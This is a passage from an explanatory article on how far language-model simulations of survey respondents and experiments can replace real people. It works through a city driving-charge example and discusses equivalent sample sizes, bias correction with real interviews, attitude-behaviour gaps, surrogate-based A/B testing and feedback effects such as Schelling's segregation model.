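Noise explains only part of what short personas miss. Participants in the GSS test changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so even an exact copy of a person might answer differently on another day. But the 31 facts account for only 19% of the variance in the European answers. If another 30% is noise, one of the levels that Suchecki and Florès consider, the remaining 51% would be stable differences between people that the persona doesn't predict. The GSS results support this, because interviews and survey answers recovered much of what demographics had missed.

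There is also direct evidence that models don't fully use the information they are given. When Park and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B the interviews and survey answers, it matched 69.0% of GSS answers. After they trained it on other participants' material and answers, it matched 75.2% for people outside the training data. Some of this gain may come from learning how Americans usually answer each question, but that can't be the main reason for the high score, because a version trained with demographics alone reached only 62.2%.

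For unfamiliar subjects, the data about each person may limit accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the full histories and real answers of up to 650 people, separately for each outcome. The correlation between its predictions and new people's answers stayed below 0.29. They conclude that correlations above 0.3 may be unrealistic with this kind of data. But 650 people are few for learning how 500 answers relate to a new question, so a larger sample might allow better predictions. Without any answers to the new question, the twins did about as well as this method would with 180 people's answers to it.

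The remedy depends on the cause. If residents' answers are mostly noise, the city gains nothing from longer interviews. If the model gives the wrong weight to facts it already has, the city can correct the weights with some residents' real answers about the charge. Nadia's objection, by contrast, is stable and has a clear cause, but a questionnaire about personality and shopping would not reveal it unless it also covered her working hours.

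## How many real respondents a simulation still needs

A city that wants to save money with a simulation needs to know how many interviews it could replace.

### The equivalent number of respondents

The average answer of n random residents has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation. Setting this equal to the simulation's squared error, e², gives

equivalent number of respondents = σ² / e²

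Suppose the simulated average for the driving charge is 4.8 and the true average is 4.0. With a standard deviation of 2.28, the simulation is off by 0.35 standard deviations. Since 1/0.35² is about 8, the officials could expect the same accuracy from interviewing about eight residents.

A simulation should be judged on many questions, because it can get one right by chance. In the table of five residents, the simulated average was exactly right, which would make the simulation worth infinitely many people. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the squared errors over many questions. Sixteen language models estimated what percentage of a population would choose each answer to 961 questions from older surveys. The models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. Guessing equal percentages for all answers was worth 4, and copying another population's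 real answer to the same question was worth 10.

On 250 poll questions asked after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49. Most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better.

On the older surveys, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents on average, and it did better than that on three questions out of four. But the tenth of the questions it predicted worst accounted for half of its squared error, and a city cannot easily tell in advance whether the model will predict its own question this badly. If the city polled residents on the same question last month, it should use that result first. For 44 questions that a pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was worth 286 respondents.

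### Why more simulated respondents do not help

Adding simulated respondents does not reduce the bias they all share. With k simulated respondents,

expected squared error = bias² + (variance of the simulated answers) / k

Suppose that, for the driving charge, the simulation has a bias of 0.8 and its simulated answers have a variance of 0.8. Going from 100 to 10,000 simulated residents reduces the squared error only from 0.648 to 0.640, so the simulation is still about as accurate as a sample of eight real people. But the usual margin of error falls from 0.18 to 0.02, which makes the larger simulation look far more precise.

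*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses questions with known answers to find how many simulated respondents one can add before the margin of error becomes misleading. From this number it estimates how many people a model represents. The estimate was about 58 people for GPT-4o on American opinion questions, and about 20 pupils or fewer for every model tested on school mathematics questions.

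Using several models helps little, because they make similar mistakes. Bang and colleagues calculate that the sixteen models would together have been worth 207 respondents if their errors had been unrelated. They were worth 25, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) also found.

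Zerhoudi identified a part of the error that is the same in every country, so it cancels out when countries are compared. A city could use the same principle to estimate opinion in one district. Suppose the simulation gives 4.8 for the whole city and 5.3 for the centre, and a real poll gives 4.0 for the whole city. Adding the simulated difference of 0.5 to the poll result gives 4.5 for the centre.

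Bang and colleagues tested this on groups such as young voters and party supporters. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates alone were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of a group. Adding the model's simulated difference between the group and the whole population to the real overall result raised this number to 116, and giving the model the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163.

### Correcting a simulation with interviews

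If the city interviews some residents, it can measure the simulation's bias and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, or rectification. For averages, it follows the logic of an older survey technique called the difference estimator, as Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. For the driving charge, it could work like this:

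1. The officials simulate an answer for each of the city's 100,000 adults, using facts they have about everyone, such as age and district. The simulated answers average 4.80.
2. They interview 400 adults at random, whose real answers average 4.05.
3. They look up the simulated answers for the same 400 people, which average 4.85. The simulation is 0.80 too high for them.
4. They subtract this gap from the citywide figure and get 4.80 − 0.80 = 4.00.

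The result is lower than the 4.05 from the interviews alone because it corrects for who was in the sample. The 400 people's simulated answers are 0.05 higher than the city's, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many of the kinds of people who support the charge.

The general formula includes a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (average simulated answer in the city) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) among the people interviewed

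The example uses a λ of 1. With a λ of 0, the formula gives the plain average of the interviews. For n interviews and a separate set of N simulated residents, the variance of the estimate is

λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(real − λ × simulated) / n

The first term is tiny when N is large, so the precision depends on how much the gap varies between people. If the simulation were exactly 0.8 too high for everyone, one interview would be enough to correct it.

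Suppose the real answers have a variance of 5.2, the simulated ones have a variance of 0.8, and their correlation across people is 0.3. With a λ of 1, the variance of the gap is 4.78. The 95% interval is then 4.00 ± 0.21, compared with 4.05 ± 0.22 from the interviews alone. The 400 interviews are now as precise as 435 would be without the simulation. The best λ, about 0.76, would make them as precise as 440.

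With the best λ and a very large N, the general result is

effective number of interviews = n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. A correlation of 0.2, the average for digital twins in the mega-study, adds only 4%. To halve the number of interviews, the city would need a correlation of 0.71. Very detailed personas might come closer, but the city would need the details for a large number of residents it does not interview.

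### When the correction works

The interval is valid however biased the model is, but only under several conditions that Wei and Zhu list. The people interviewed and the people simulated must represent the same population, after any weighting. If angry drivers refuse to be interviewed, the correction does not make up for their absence. The officials must also record the facts about both groups in the same way. The model must not have learned from the answers used to measure the gap, since it would fit them unusually well and make the gap look too small. The sample must be large enough for the usual formulas to work.

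The gain in precision disappears when the correlation is close to zero. With λ fixed at 1, the correction can make the estimate less precise. If the simulated answers in the example had a variance of 5.2 instead of 0.8, the variance of the gap would be 7.28, and the 400 interviews would be only as precise as 286 without the correction. The city should therefore choose λ from the data and use each persona's expected answer instead of a random draw.

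With very few interviews, it can be better to treat the simulation as a few extra respondents. Bang and colleagues show that n interviews and a simulation worth r respondents give an estimate worth n + r respondents if the city weights them n to r. With 20 interviews, a simulation worth eight respondents brings the total to 28, while a correction with a correlation of 0.3 brings it to 22. With 1,000 interviews, the correction does better, bringing the total to 1,099 rather than 1,008. But the weighted average keeps part of the simulation's bias, so the usual margin of error does not apply.

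### Measured savings

Wei and Zhu tested the correction on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using basic facts about more than 3 million people from a census survey. Conventional models trained on earlier surveys increased the effective number of interviews by 12% for health questions and 7.5% for opinions. The best language models added less than 3%, but they need no earlier answers to the same question. When predicting how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

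*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of simulating answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 real answers and a well-chosen λ reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. Most of the improvement came from the real answers, since the chosen λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3. The simulations increased the effective number of interviews by up to 14% for diet, but by less than 7% on average for every method.

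They also studied how to divide 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on them, and correcting its output. The error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning. Larger shares gave a somewhat greater gain in precision but increased the error. Fine-tuning on 200 answers leaves 800 for the correction, which would have to add 25% to match the precision of a plain average of all 1,000. None of the measured gains was that large. Fine-tuning makes more sense with answers from earlier surveys, because the city cannot use those to measure the gap on a new question.

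Digital twins contain much more about each person, but they may still save few interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined twins from Twin-2K-500 in 12 experiments that each compared two groups. A twin can save interviews only if it predicts who will answer unusually high or low within a group. The median correlation within groups was 0.028, and even the highest, 0.26, could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%.

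One experiment tested how the framing of a choice affects people. The real effect was 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' effect was 0.94, but the correlation was 0.003, so the twins could save almost no interviews. Wang and colleagues also asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. By the formula above, this requires a correlation of at least √0.1, or about 0.32, and no experiment came close.

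These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. In a second test, on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, newer models came closer to the average human results. But their correlations with individual answers did not always improve, and the largest possible reduction in variance was 6.9%.

Predictions can also make randomised experiments more precise. If the city charges a random half of 75 volunteers, that half may by chance contain more people who depend on their cars. A model can predict each volunteer's driving with and without the charge, and these predictions can be used to adjust for the imbalance. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) found that this adjustment could match the precision of standard methods with up to 20% fewer participants in samples of 75. In larger samples, the reduction in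 variance compared with standard adjustment levelled off at 2% to 3%, because the standard method has more data from the participants themselves.

Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?*, propose a method that gives less weight to language models' predictions when they are poor and adjusts that weight for different kinds of participants. The confidence interval remains valid even if the models are biased.

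### Trying out draft questions

A simulation can help the city decide which questions to include before it runs its survey. The simulated percentages can be wrong, because officials only need to compare the draft questions with one another. If every simulated average is too high by the same amount, the questions stay in the same order.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 people from the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey and had it answer 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered the new survey, and later compared the simulated and real rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

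| Ranking of the 22 questions by | Simulated against real | One half of the real sample against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation predicted fairly well which questions would get high answers and which would divide the city from the surrounding county. It did worst on political differences, but these were so small that their order often differed even between the two halves of the real sample. Its failure to predict how much answers would vary matters more for choosing questions, because a question that everyone answers alike wastes space in the survey.

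The simulated answers would have been a poor substitute for the survey. Their distribution differed detectably from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving them out raised the correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.80. The original correlation is still uncertain because there were so few questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90. Bafna and colleagues also did not test whether survey designers who use such rankings produce better surveys.

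### Questions nobody has answered

To measure the gap between real and simulated answers, the city needs people who have answered the question. If the council wants to keep its plan secret, it cannot ask anyone about the charge.

Real answers to some survey questions can slightly improve a model's predictions for others. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the real results for half of a survey, its predictions for the other half became as accurate as a sample of 50 respondents, up from 31. The improvement was largest when the two halves contained closely related questions, such as ratings of different politicians. Asking people the questions directly is still much more efficient, since 100 interviews about the half it was given improved accuracy only as much as adding 19 respondents would.

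The city could also use a correction from elsewhere, but it would have to assume that the simulation makes the same error in both places. Wang and colleagues transferred a correction from one sample of Americans to another, but could not check its accuracy because the second sample had never answered the questions.

If the council is willing to publish its plan, it can ask residents whether they support the charge before introducing it, and use their answers to correct the simulated opinions. It can't yet correct the simulated driving, because no resident has had to pay the charge and there is no real driving under it to compare.

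## Predicting the effect of a policy or a message

The city could simulate the effect of the charge on driving, and also the effect of smaller interventions, such as a leaflet explaining what the money would pay for. In both cases it wants to predict a change, and a simulation that predicts people's answers well may still predict changes badly.

### Levels and changes

Suppose the city sends the leaflet to a random half of its residents. Support for the charge is 50% among those who did not get it and 54% among those who did. A simulation predicts 52% and 51%, respectively. Both predictions are within three points of the actual figures, which would be respectable for a poll. But the leaflet raises support by four points, while the simulation predicts that it will lower support by one.

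The error in an effect is the difference between two errors:

error in the effect = error with the leaflet − error without it

Here that is −3 − 2 = −5 points. A simulation that gave 65% and 69% would be 15 points too high both times and would still get the effect exactly right. If the two errors have the same typical size e and a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the effect is

e × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

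If the error e in each group's estimate is 2.5 points, the error in the difference between the groups is 3.5 points when their errors are unrelated and 1.1 points when they correlate at 0.9. Many errors should cancel because the same model answers for the same personas in both groups, but an error in how the model responds to the leaflet does not cancel, because it affects only one group.

### Seventy survey experiments

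In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 the messages, the questions and descriptions of hypothetical respondents, and had it estimate the respondents' answers. They calculated a message's predicted effect as the difference between the average estimated answers with and without it.

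Across the 476 effects in the working paper, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90, so memorised results do not explain its accuracy. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was again strong, including for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff, and for open-weight models. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people.

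*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result in an independent test on a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 0.07.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out that GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size. Suppose three leaflets raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points, and the simulation predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is 1, but if a leaflet is worth its cost only when it gains at least 5 points, the council would wrongly send out the third one.

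The doubling does not affect the choice between leaflets. If predicted and real effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, picking the leaflet with the highest predicted effect gives, on average, r times the improvement over a random pick that the council would get by knowing the real effects. With an r of 0.85, the council would get 85% of the possible gain on average.

That calculation requires the correlation among the leaflets the council is choosing between, which may be much lower than a correlation across 70 different experiments. Suppose three messages have real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points in one experiment, and another three have effects of 11, 12 and 13 in a second. A simulation predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first experiment and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. The overall correlation is 0.95 because the simulation correctly predicts which experiment had the stronger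 messages, even though it ranks the messages within each experiment in exactly the wrong order.

The *Nature* paper's second archive, which more closely resembles the council's choice, contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions for the same purpose. The correlations there were lower. The narrower range of interventions may be one reason, but megastudies also differ from the other experiments in other ways. Pooled expert forecasts were about as accurate as the model's, so the council would not necessarily do better by hiring consultants.

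It could do better by using both. Combined forecasts from GPT-4 and from people were more accurate than either alone. If two unbiased forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of c, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + c) / 2)

Averaging two equally accurate predictions reduces the error by 13% if the correlation between their errors, c, is 0.5, but by only about 1% if c is 0.95. People and language models seem to make different enough mistakes for averaging to help, whereas different language models usually make similar mistakes.

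Simulations have more trouble with interactions, where an effect depends on something else, than with main effects, which are averages. A simulation might correctly predict that the leaflet raises support on average but miss that it wins over people who live near a bus route and annoys people who do not. A council that wants to send different leaflets to different districts needs to predict interactions like this. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on adaptive questioning by language models, cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and distorted the effect sizes.

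People who want to do harm can also use a model to rank messages. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. As Bickley notes, a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most effective existing ones.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

A council that has never tested a leaflet has no real effect to compare with the simulated one, though it can compare simulated answers with a survey. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make simulated and real behaviour interchangeable, through better prompts or fine-tuning, as heuristic approaches. A close match achieved this way does not formally guarantee that the simulated causal effects are accurate.

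Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how misleading the match can be. They used a climate change experiment in which 59,508 people from 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions or none. One intervention told people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and another had them write a letter to future generations. The experimenters measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies on scales from 0 to 100. They measured action by the number of trees, from 0 to 8, that participants got planted by doing a task. Li and Ji converted this number to a scale from 0 to 100.

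GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then simulated every participant from a profile that included education, household appliances and political orientation. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two ordinary regressions.

| | Three language models | Two regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for one person's score | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 to 23.7 points |
| Average error in a treatment effect | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

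The language models predicted individual scores nearly as well as the regressions, but their errors in predicting the interventions' effects were about twice as large. The regressions had an advantage in predicting effects because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from other people who had received each intervention, and the council would not have such answers for a leaflet nobody has read.

Simulated effects were not noticeably more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic. The rank correlation between errors in individual scores and errors in effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries ranked among the ten most accurate on both measures, when chance alone would give between one and two on average.

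This relation could look weaker than it is because the measured effects are noisy. The experiment had about 80 people per country and condition. If their scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would put a measured effect about 3 points away from the true one on average.

Noise is a much less plausible explanation for Li and Ji's result. They compared several prompts on people who had received no intervention, as a council would have to before a trial. The prompt that did best included the real answers of six similar people. It produced the most realistic answers with all three models, but it made the predicted effects of the interventions less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the predicted effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The error rose even though the six examples for each person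 who had received an intervention came from others who had received the same one.

Another prompt had the model infer each person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting the outcome. It improved predictions of the effects in eight of the nine combinations, with an overall error of 5.4 to 5.8 points. A council that chose its prompt by realism would not have picked this one consistently. The small average error does not prove skill, though, because a forecaster who always predicted no effect would also have a small error if the real effects were small.

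Li and Ji found no consistent relation between realism and accurate effects in two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total.

### What people say and what they do

The largest errors concerned tree planting. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and the number of trees planted correlated at only 0.11. Many people worried about the climate planted few trees, and some unworried people planted many. Psychologists call this mismatch the attitude–behaviour gap or value–action gap.

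Simulated participants were far more consistent than real ones. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation between belief and action was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the prompt about values, even though the model predicted the three outcomes in separate runs. A simulated resident who supports the driving charge for environmental reasons would probably also give up the car, while a real one might keep driving.

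Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions. When they reversed the argument about scientific agreement so that it argued against climate action, the simulated effects on belief and policy support moved in the expected direction. The simulated effects on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. The model seemed to detect which position the text argued for but to lack a good basis for predicting what people would then do.

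Telling the model about the gap did not reliably help. An instruction to treat attitudes and behaviour as independent made the predicted effects on action less accurate for all three interventions, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. A milder instruction, that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes, reduced the error by 2.1 points for one intervention, hardly changed it for another, and increased it by 8.1 points for the third.

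The overly tight link is therefore only part of the explanation, as Li and Ji acknowledge. It is also puzzling that, in their results, the prompt with the tightest link between belief and action produced the most accurate effects overall. Experience may matter too, since Li and Ji found that interventions that rely on group norms were easier to simulate than those in which participants have to imagine something for themselves. For example, a language model has the instructions for writing a letter to future generations, but not the thoughts a person has while writing it.

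Similarly, long interviews improved predictions of people's opinions but not of their choices with real money in the economic games described earlier. For the driving charge, the risk of error is greatest if the city infers how much people will drive from whether they support the charge. Even if 20% of residents, real or simulated, say in a survey that they would switch to the bus, the city still does not know how many will do so.

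### Why the two results can both be true

The American and the international tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Hewitt and colleagues | Li and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly GPT-4 | Three lightweight models |
| People | Americans | People in 62 countries |
| Outcomes | Answers to survey questions | Beliefs, policy support and tree planting |
| Subjects | Many areas of social science | Climate change |
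| Measure of success | Correlation with real effects | Distance from real effects |

The last difference alone could produce a good result in one study and a bad one in the other. A simulation that doubles every effect correlates perfectly with the real effects, but each of its errors is as large as the effect itself. Both studies found large errors in effect size, and Li and Ji's measure doesn't take into account whether the simulation ranked the interventions correctly.

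The two studies don't show whether a more capable model would have predicted tree planting in 62 countries, or whether the lightweight models would have done well on American survey questions. All of these models are also old by late-2026 standards. Researchers could settle much of this by running one current model on both sets of experiments and reporting both measures, separately for attitudes and behaviour. Until someone does, the council has good evidence that a simulation can help it compare messages for an American audience, but little reason to trust simulated effects on behaviour.

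### Predicting the direction of field experiments

A field experiment measures what people do in their ordinary lives, for example whether they take a job after receiving training. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) extracted 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers reporting such experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, GPT-4o received a description of the experiment and three options in random order: the real conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time when it first had to identify the deciding factors. GPT-3.5 was right 68% of the time with the same procedure.

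This is compatible with the poor results for tree planting because the task was much easier. Chen and colleagues removed numbers from the conclusions, so the model had to predict only the direction of the effect. For the driving charge, predicting that traffic would fall would have been enough, and hardly anyone doubts that it would.

Random guessing would score 33%, but that baseline may be too low. Papers in leading journals seldom have "no relationship" as their main conclusion, so a model that has learned to reject that option can score 50% by guessing between the other two. From that baseline, 78% is a little over halfway to a perfect score. The council also needs to know when an intervention will do nothing, and a collection of published successes is a poor test of whether a model can predict that.

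GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and its accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it was not simply repeating results from its training data. But economists often circulate their papers for years before a journal publishes them, so the training data may have included some of the 2024 papers' results.

The model made each prediction 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A council that ran the same prompt again to check an answer would therefore usually get the same answer, even if it was wrong.

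Chen and colleagues looked for the source of these errors and found signs that the models had difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The subject alone did not explain the errors, but its combination with the tone of the conclusion sometimes did. With the simpler prompt, for example, GPT-4o predicted positive conclusions about ethnicity better than negative ones. Yet subject and tone together explained at most 8% of the variation in accuracy, and less than 2% for the best combination of model and prompt, so the council could not use them to judge whether its own question belonged to the 18%.

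### When a simulated experiment can replace a real one

Companies that run websites constantly compare two versions of a page on randomly chosen users, which is called A/B testing. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), three researchers at Spotify, worked out what would have to be true for a language model to replace the users. They borrow the idea of a surrogate from medicine. A trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure instead of heart attacks, which would take years to observe. Blood pressure is a good surrogate if it captures all of the drug's effect on heart attacks. If the drug also damages the heart in some other way, the trial will miss the damage.

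For the driving charge, the simulated number of trips is the surrogate and the real number is the outcome. The simulated trips may be wrong as long as the city can translate them into real ones. Suppose earlier experiments with parking fees gave it this rule:

real trips = 1.5 + 0.5 × simulated trips

In the table of five residents, the simulated trips fell from 3.0 to 1.8 a week. The rule turns these into 3.0 and 2.4, which are the real averages, so the translated effect is −0.6 instead of −1.2. In general, with μ as the translation rule,

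effect = average of μ(persona, simulated answer) with the charge − the same average without it

Persson and colleagues prove that this gives the true average effect under two conditions. One is surrogacy, which means that once the city knows a resident's persona and simulated answer, also knowing whether that resident has to pay does not help it predict their real number of trips. Surrogacy would fail if, for instance, drivers had to register online to pay the charge and the simulation ignored that this put some of them off driving, whatever the price. Residents facing the charge would then drive less than others with the same simulated answer.

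The other condition, comparability, requires that the rule relating simulated effects to real ones in the earlier experiments still hold in the new one. Drivers could avoid the parking fee by leaving the car in a side street, but they cannot avoid the charge that way, because there is a camera on every road into the centre. A simulated drop of one trip might then correspond to a real drop of half a trip for the fee and a whole trip for the charge.

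There is also a technical trap. A single answer from a language model is partly random, and a rule fitted to such answers makes effects look too small. With K answers per persona, and a straight-line rule, the estimated effect shrinks by the factor

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / K)

If signal and noise have equal variance, using one answer per persona would halve the effect, while averaging ten would retain 91% of it.

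The Spotify team tried the method on thousands of headline tests run by the website Upworthy, using GPT-4o-mini to predict how often people would click on each headline. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the uncorrected predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. In the American survey experiments, GPT-4 had predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, so no single correction works everywhere. Halving the predictions would roughly fix the survey experiments, but it would reduce the predicted effect on clicks to less than a fifth of the real one.

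The researchers learned the correction from real clicks in past tests. They then checked it on tests they had held back, comparing the average corrected prediction with the average real outcome in each group. A straight-line correction failed, missing the real effect by 3.8 standard errors, but more flexible corrections based on decision trees passed.

Passing this test does not prove that surrogacy holds, even for headlines, and it gives no assurance about a new kind of intervention. To check the rule for the driving charge, the city would need driving data that it won't have until the charge starts. New policies can also change what people expect, as Lucas argued, and this may change the relation between simulated and real driving.

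Persson and colleagues do offer a limit on one kind of error, which arises when the new simulated answers fall outside the range of the old ones. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, such as whether someone drives on a given day, the limit is

2 × (D₀ + D₁)

where D₀ and D₁ are the shares of the distributions, without and with the intervention, that do not overlap with the earlier data. Even with 90% overlap in both groups, the limit is 0.4, or 40 percentage points. That is too wide to be of use to a city that hopes to cut driving by 20%, and it does not cover changes in the translation rule itself.

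Spotify admits that headlines are close to an ideal case. The interventions are short texts of the same kind, the outcome is a click, and there are thousands of past experiments to learn from. A city, by contrast, may have run only two or three transport experiments. The translation rule is also specific to one version of one model, and may stop working when the developer replaces that version.

### From comparing leaflets to an untried charge

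Ranking several leaflets is the easiest of the city's tasks. It does not matter if the simulation exaggerates all their effects, and misordering two nearly equal leaflets does little harm. Spotify recommends using simulations to discard weak ideas before testing the rest on people. The council can also run a simple check by rewriting a leaflet to argue against the charge. If simulated support for the charge still rises by the same amount, the council should ignore the result. If support falls, the simulation has passed only a minimal test.

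Estimating how many points a leaflet will gain is harder, because the council needs to know how much the simulation overestimates or underestimates such effects. It could learn this from earlier experiments with similar leaflets, perhaps in other cities. If there are none, it could send its two best leaflets to a few hundred residents each, although a test of that size would detect only a large effect. With 400 residents in each group and support near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 7 points.

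Predicting driving behaviour also requires accounting for the difference between what people say and what they do. For this, the city should prefer records of behaviour, such as traffic counts from cities that already have a charge, to simulated intentions.

Reactions to something unprecedented are the hardest to predict, because there are no earlier effects to use in correcting the predictions. For example, residents might see a driving charge that rises with income as fair or as an intrusion into their finances, and either reaction could outweigh the effect of the price.

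This order is only a rule of thumb. A small increase in an existing parking fee changes behaviour, but the city may predict its effect more accurately than the effect of a leaflet on a new subject, because it has seen drivers respond to similar increases. To get comparable evidence for the income-based charge, it would have to bill some real drivers first.

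## Simulating people who influence one another

The forecasts so far treat residents separately and then average the results. This works for private opinions about the charge, but it can fail for driving, because each person's choice changes the traffic for everyone else.

Suppose a €5 charge would cut car trips by 24% if the roads stayed as busy as they are now. In fact the roads will clear, which will tempt some people back into their cars. If every 1% fall in traffic brings back 0.25% of trips, the total fall x satisfies

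x = 24 − 0.25x

The solution is 19.2%, so €5 is no longer enough for a council that wants a cut of at least 20%. In general,

x = d / (1 − k)

where d is the direct effect and k is the further change that each 1% change in traffic causes through other people's reactions. Here k is −0.25. If people instead gave up driving because their friends had done so, k would be positive, and a k of 0.25 would increase the fall to 32%.

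A trial can miss this feedback. If the city charged a random half of its drivers, both halves would drive on the same emptier roads. The feedback would cancel out in the comparison, and the trial would show the full 24%.

Feedback can also turn a tiny difference between people into a huge difference between groups. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with an example that fits a protest against the charge. Among 100 residents, one will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up protesting. But if the resident who needed one other protester needs two instead, only the first resident protests. A survey could measure the number of protesters each resident needs exactly for 99 of the 100 residents, and the average to within 0.01, and still lead to a prediction of 100 protesters when only one turns up.

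### Schelling's segregation model

In the best-known model of this kind, from Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), people from two groups move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group.

A small version fits on a sheet of paper. Six Xs and six Os stand in a circle, written here as a row whose last person stands next to the first. Everyone has four neighbours, two on each side, and wants at least two of them to be of their own kind. If the two kinds alternate, everyone is content:

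X O X O X O X O X O X O

Then the people in places 6 and 7 swap:

X O X O X X O O X O X O

The people in places 4, 6, 7 and 9 now have only one neighbour of their own kind. They take turns from left to right. Anyone who is still discontented moves to the nearest gap with at least two suitable neighbours, and goes right if two gaps are equally near. The O in place 4 moves right past two Xs and joins the pair of Os. This satisfies the people in places 6 and 7, who stay where they are. The X in place 9 moves right past two people and stands next to another X:

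X O X X X O O O O X X O

These moves have upset the people in places 2, 10 and 12. The O in place 2 moves right past three Xs to join the other Os. The X in place 10 changes places with the X beside it. The O in place 12 moves left past two Xs and joins the other Os:

X X X X O O O O O O X X

Everyone is content again, but all the Xs now stand together, and so do all the Os. On average, 75% of a person's neighbours are of their own kind, although everyone would have accepted 50%. If an interviewer had asked all twelve people about their preferences, they would have answered correctly, but their answers would not have indicated this result.

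Schelling's own row had 70 people in random order, each with eight neighbours, and 26 were discontented at the start. After two rounds of moves, the row had six clusters and 81.5% of neighbours were alike. Thirty people had no neighbours of the other kind. Other random rows produced between five and eight clusters.

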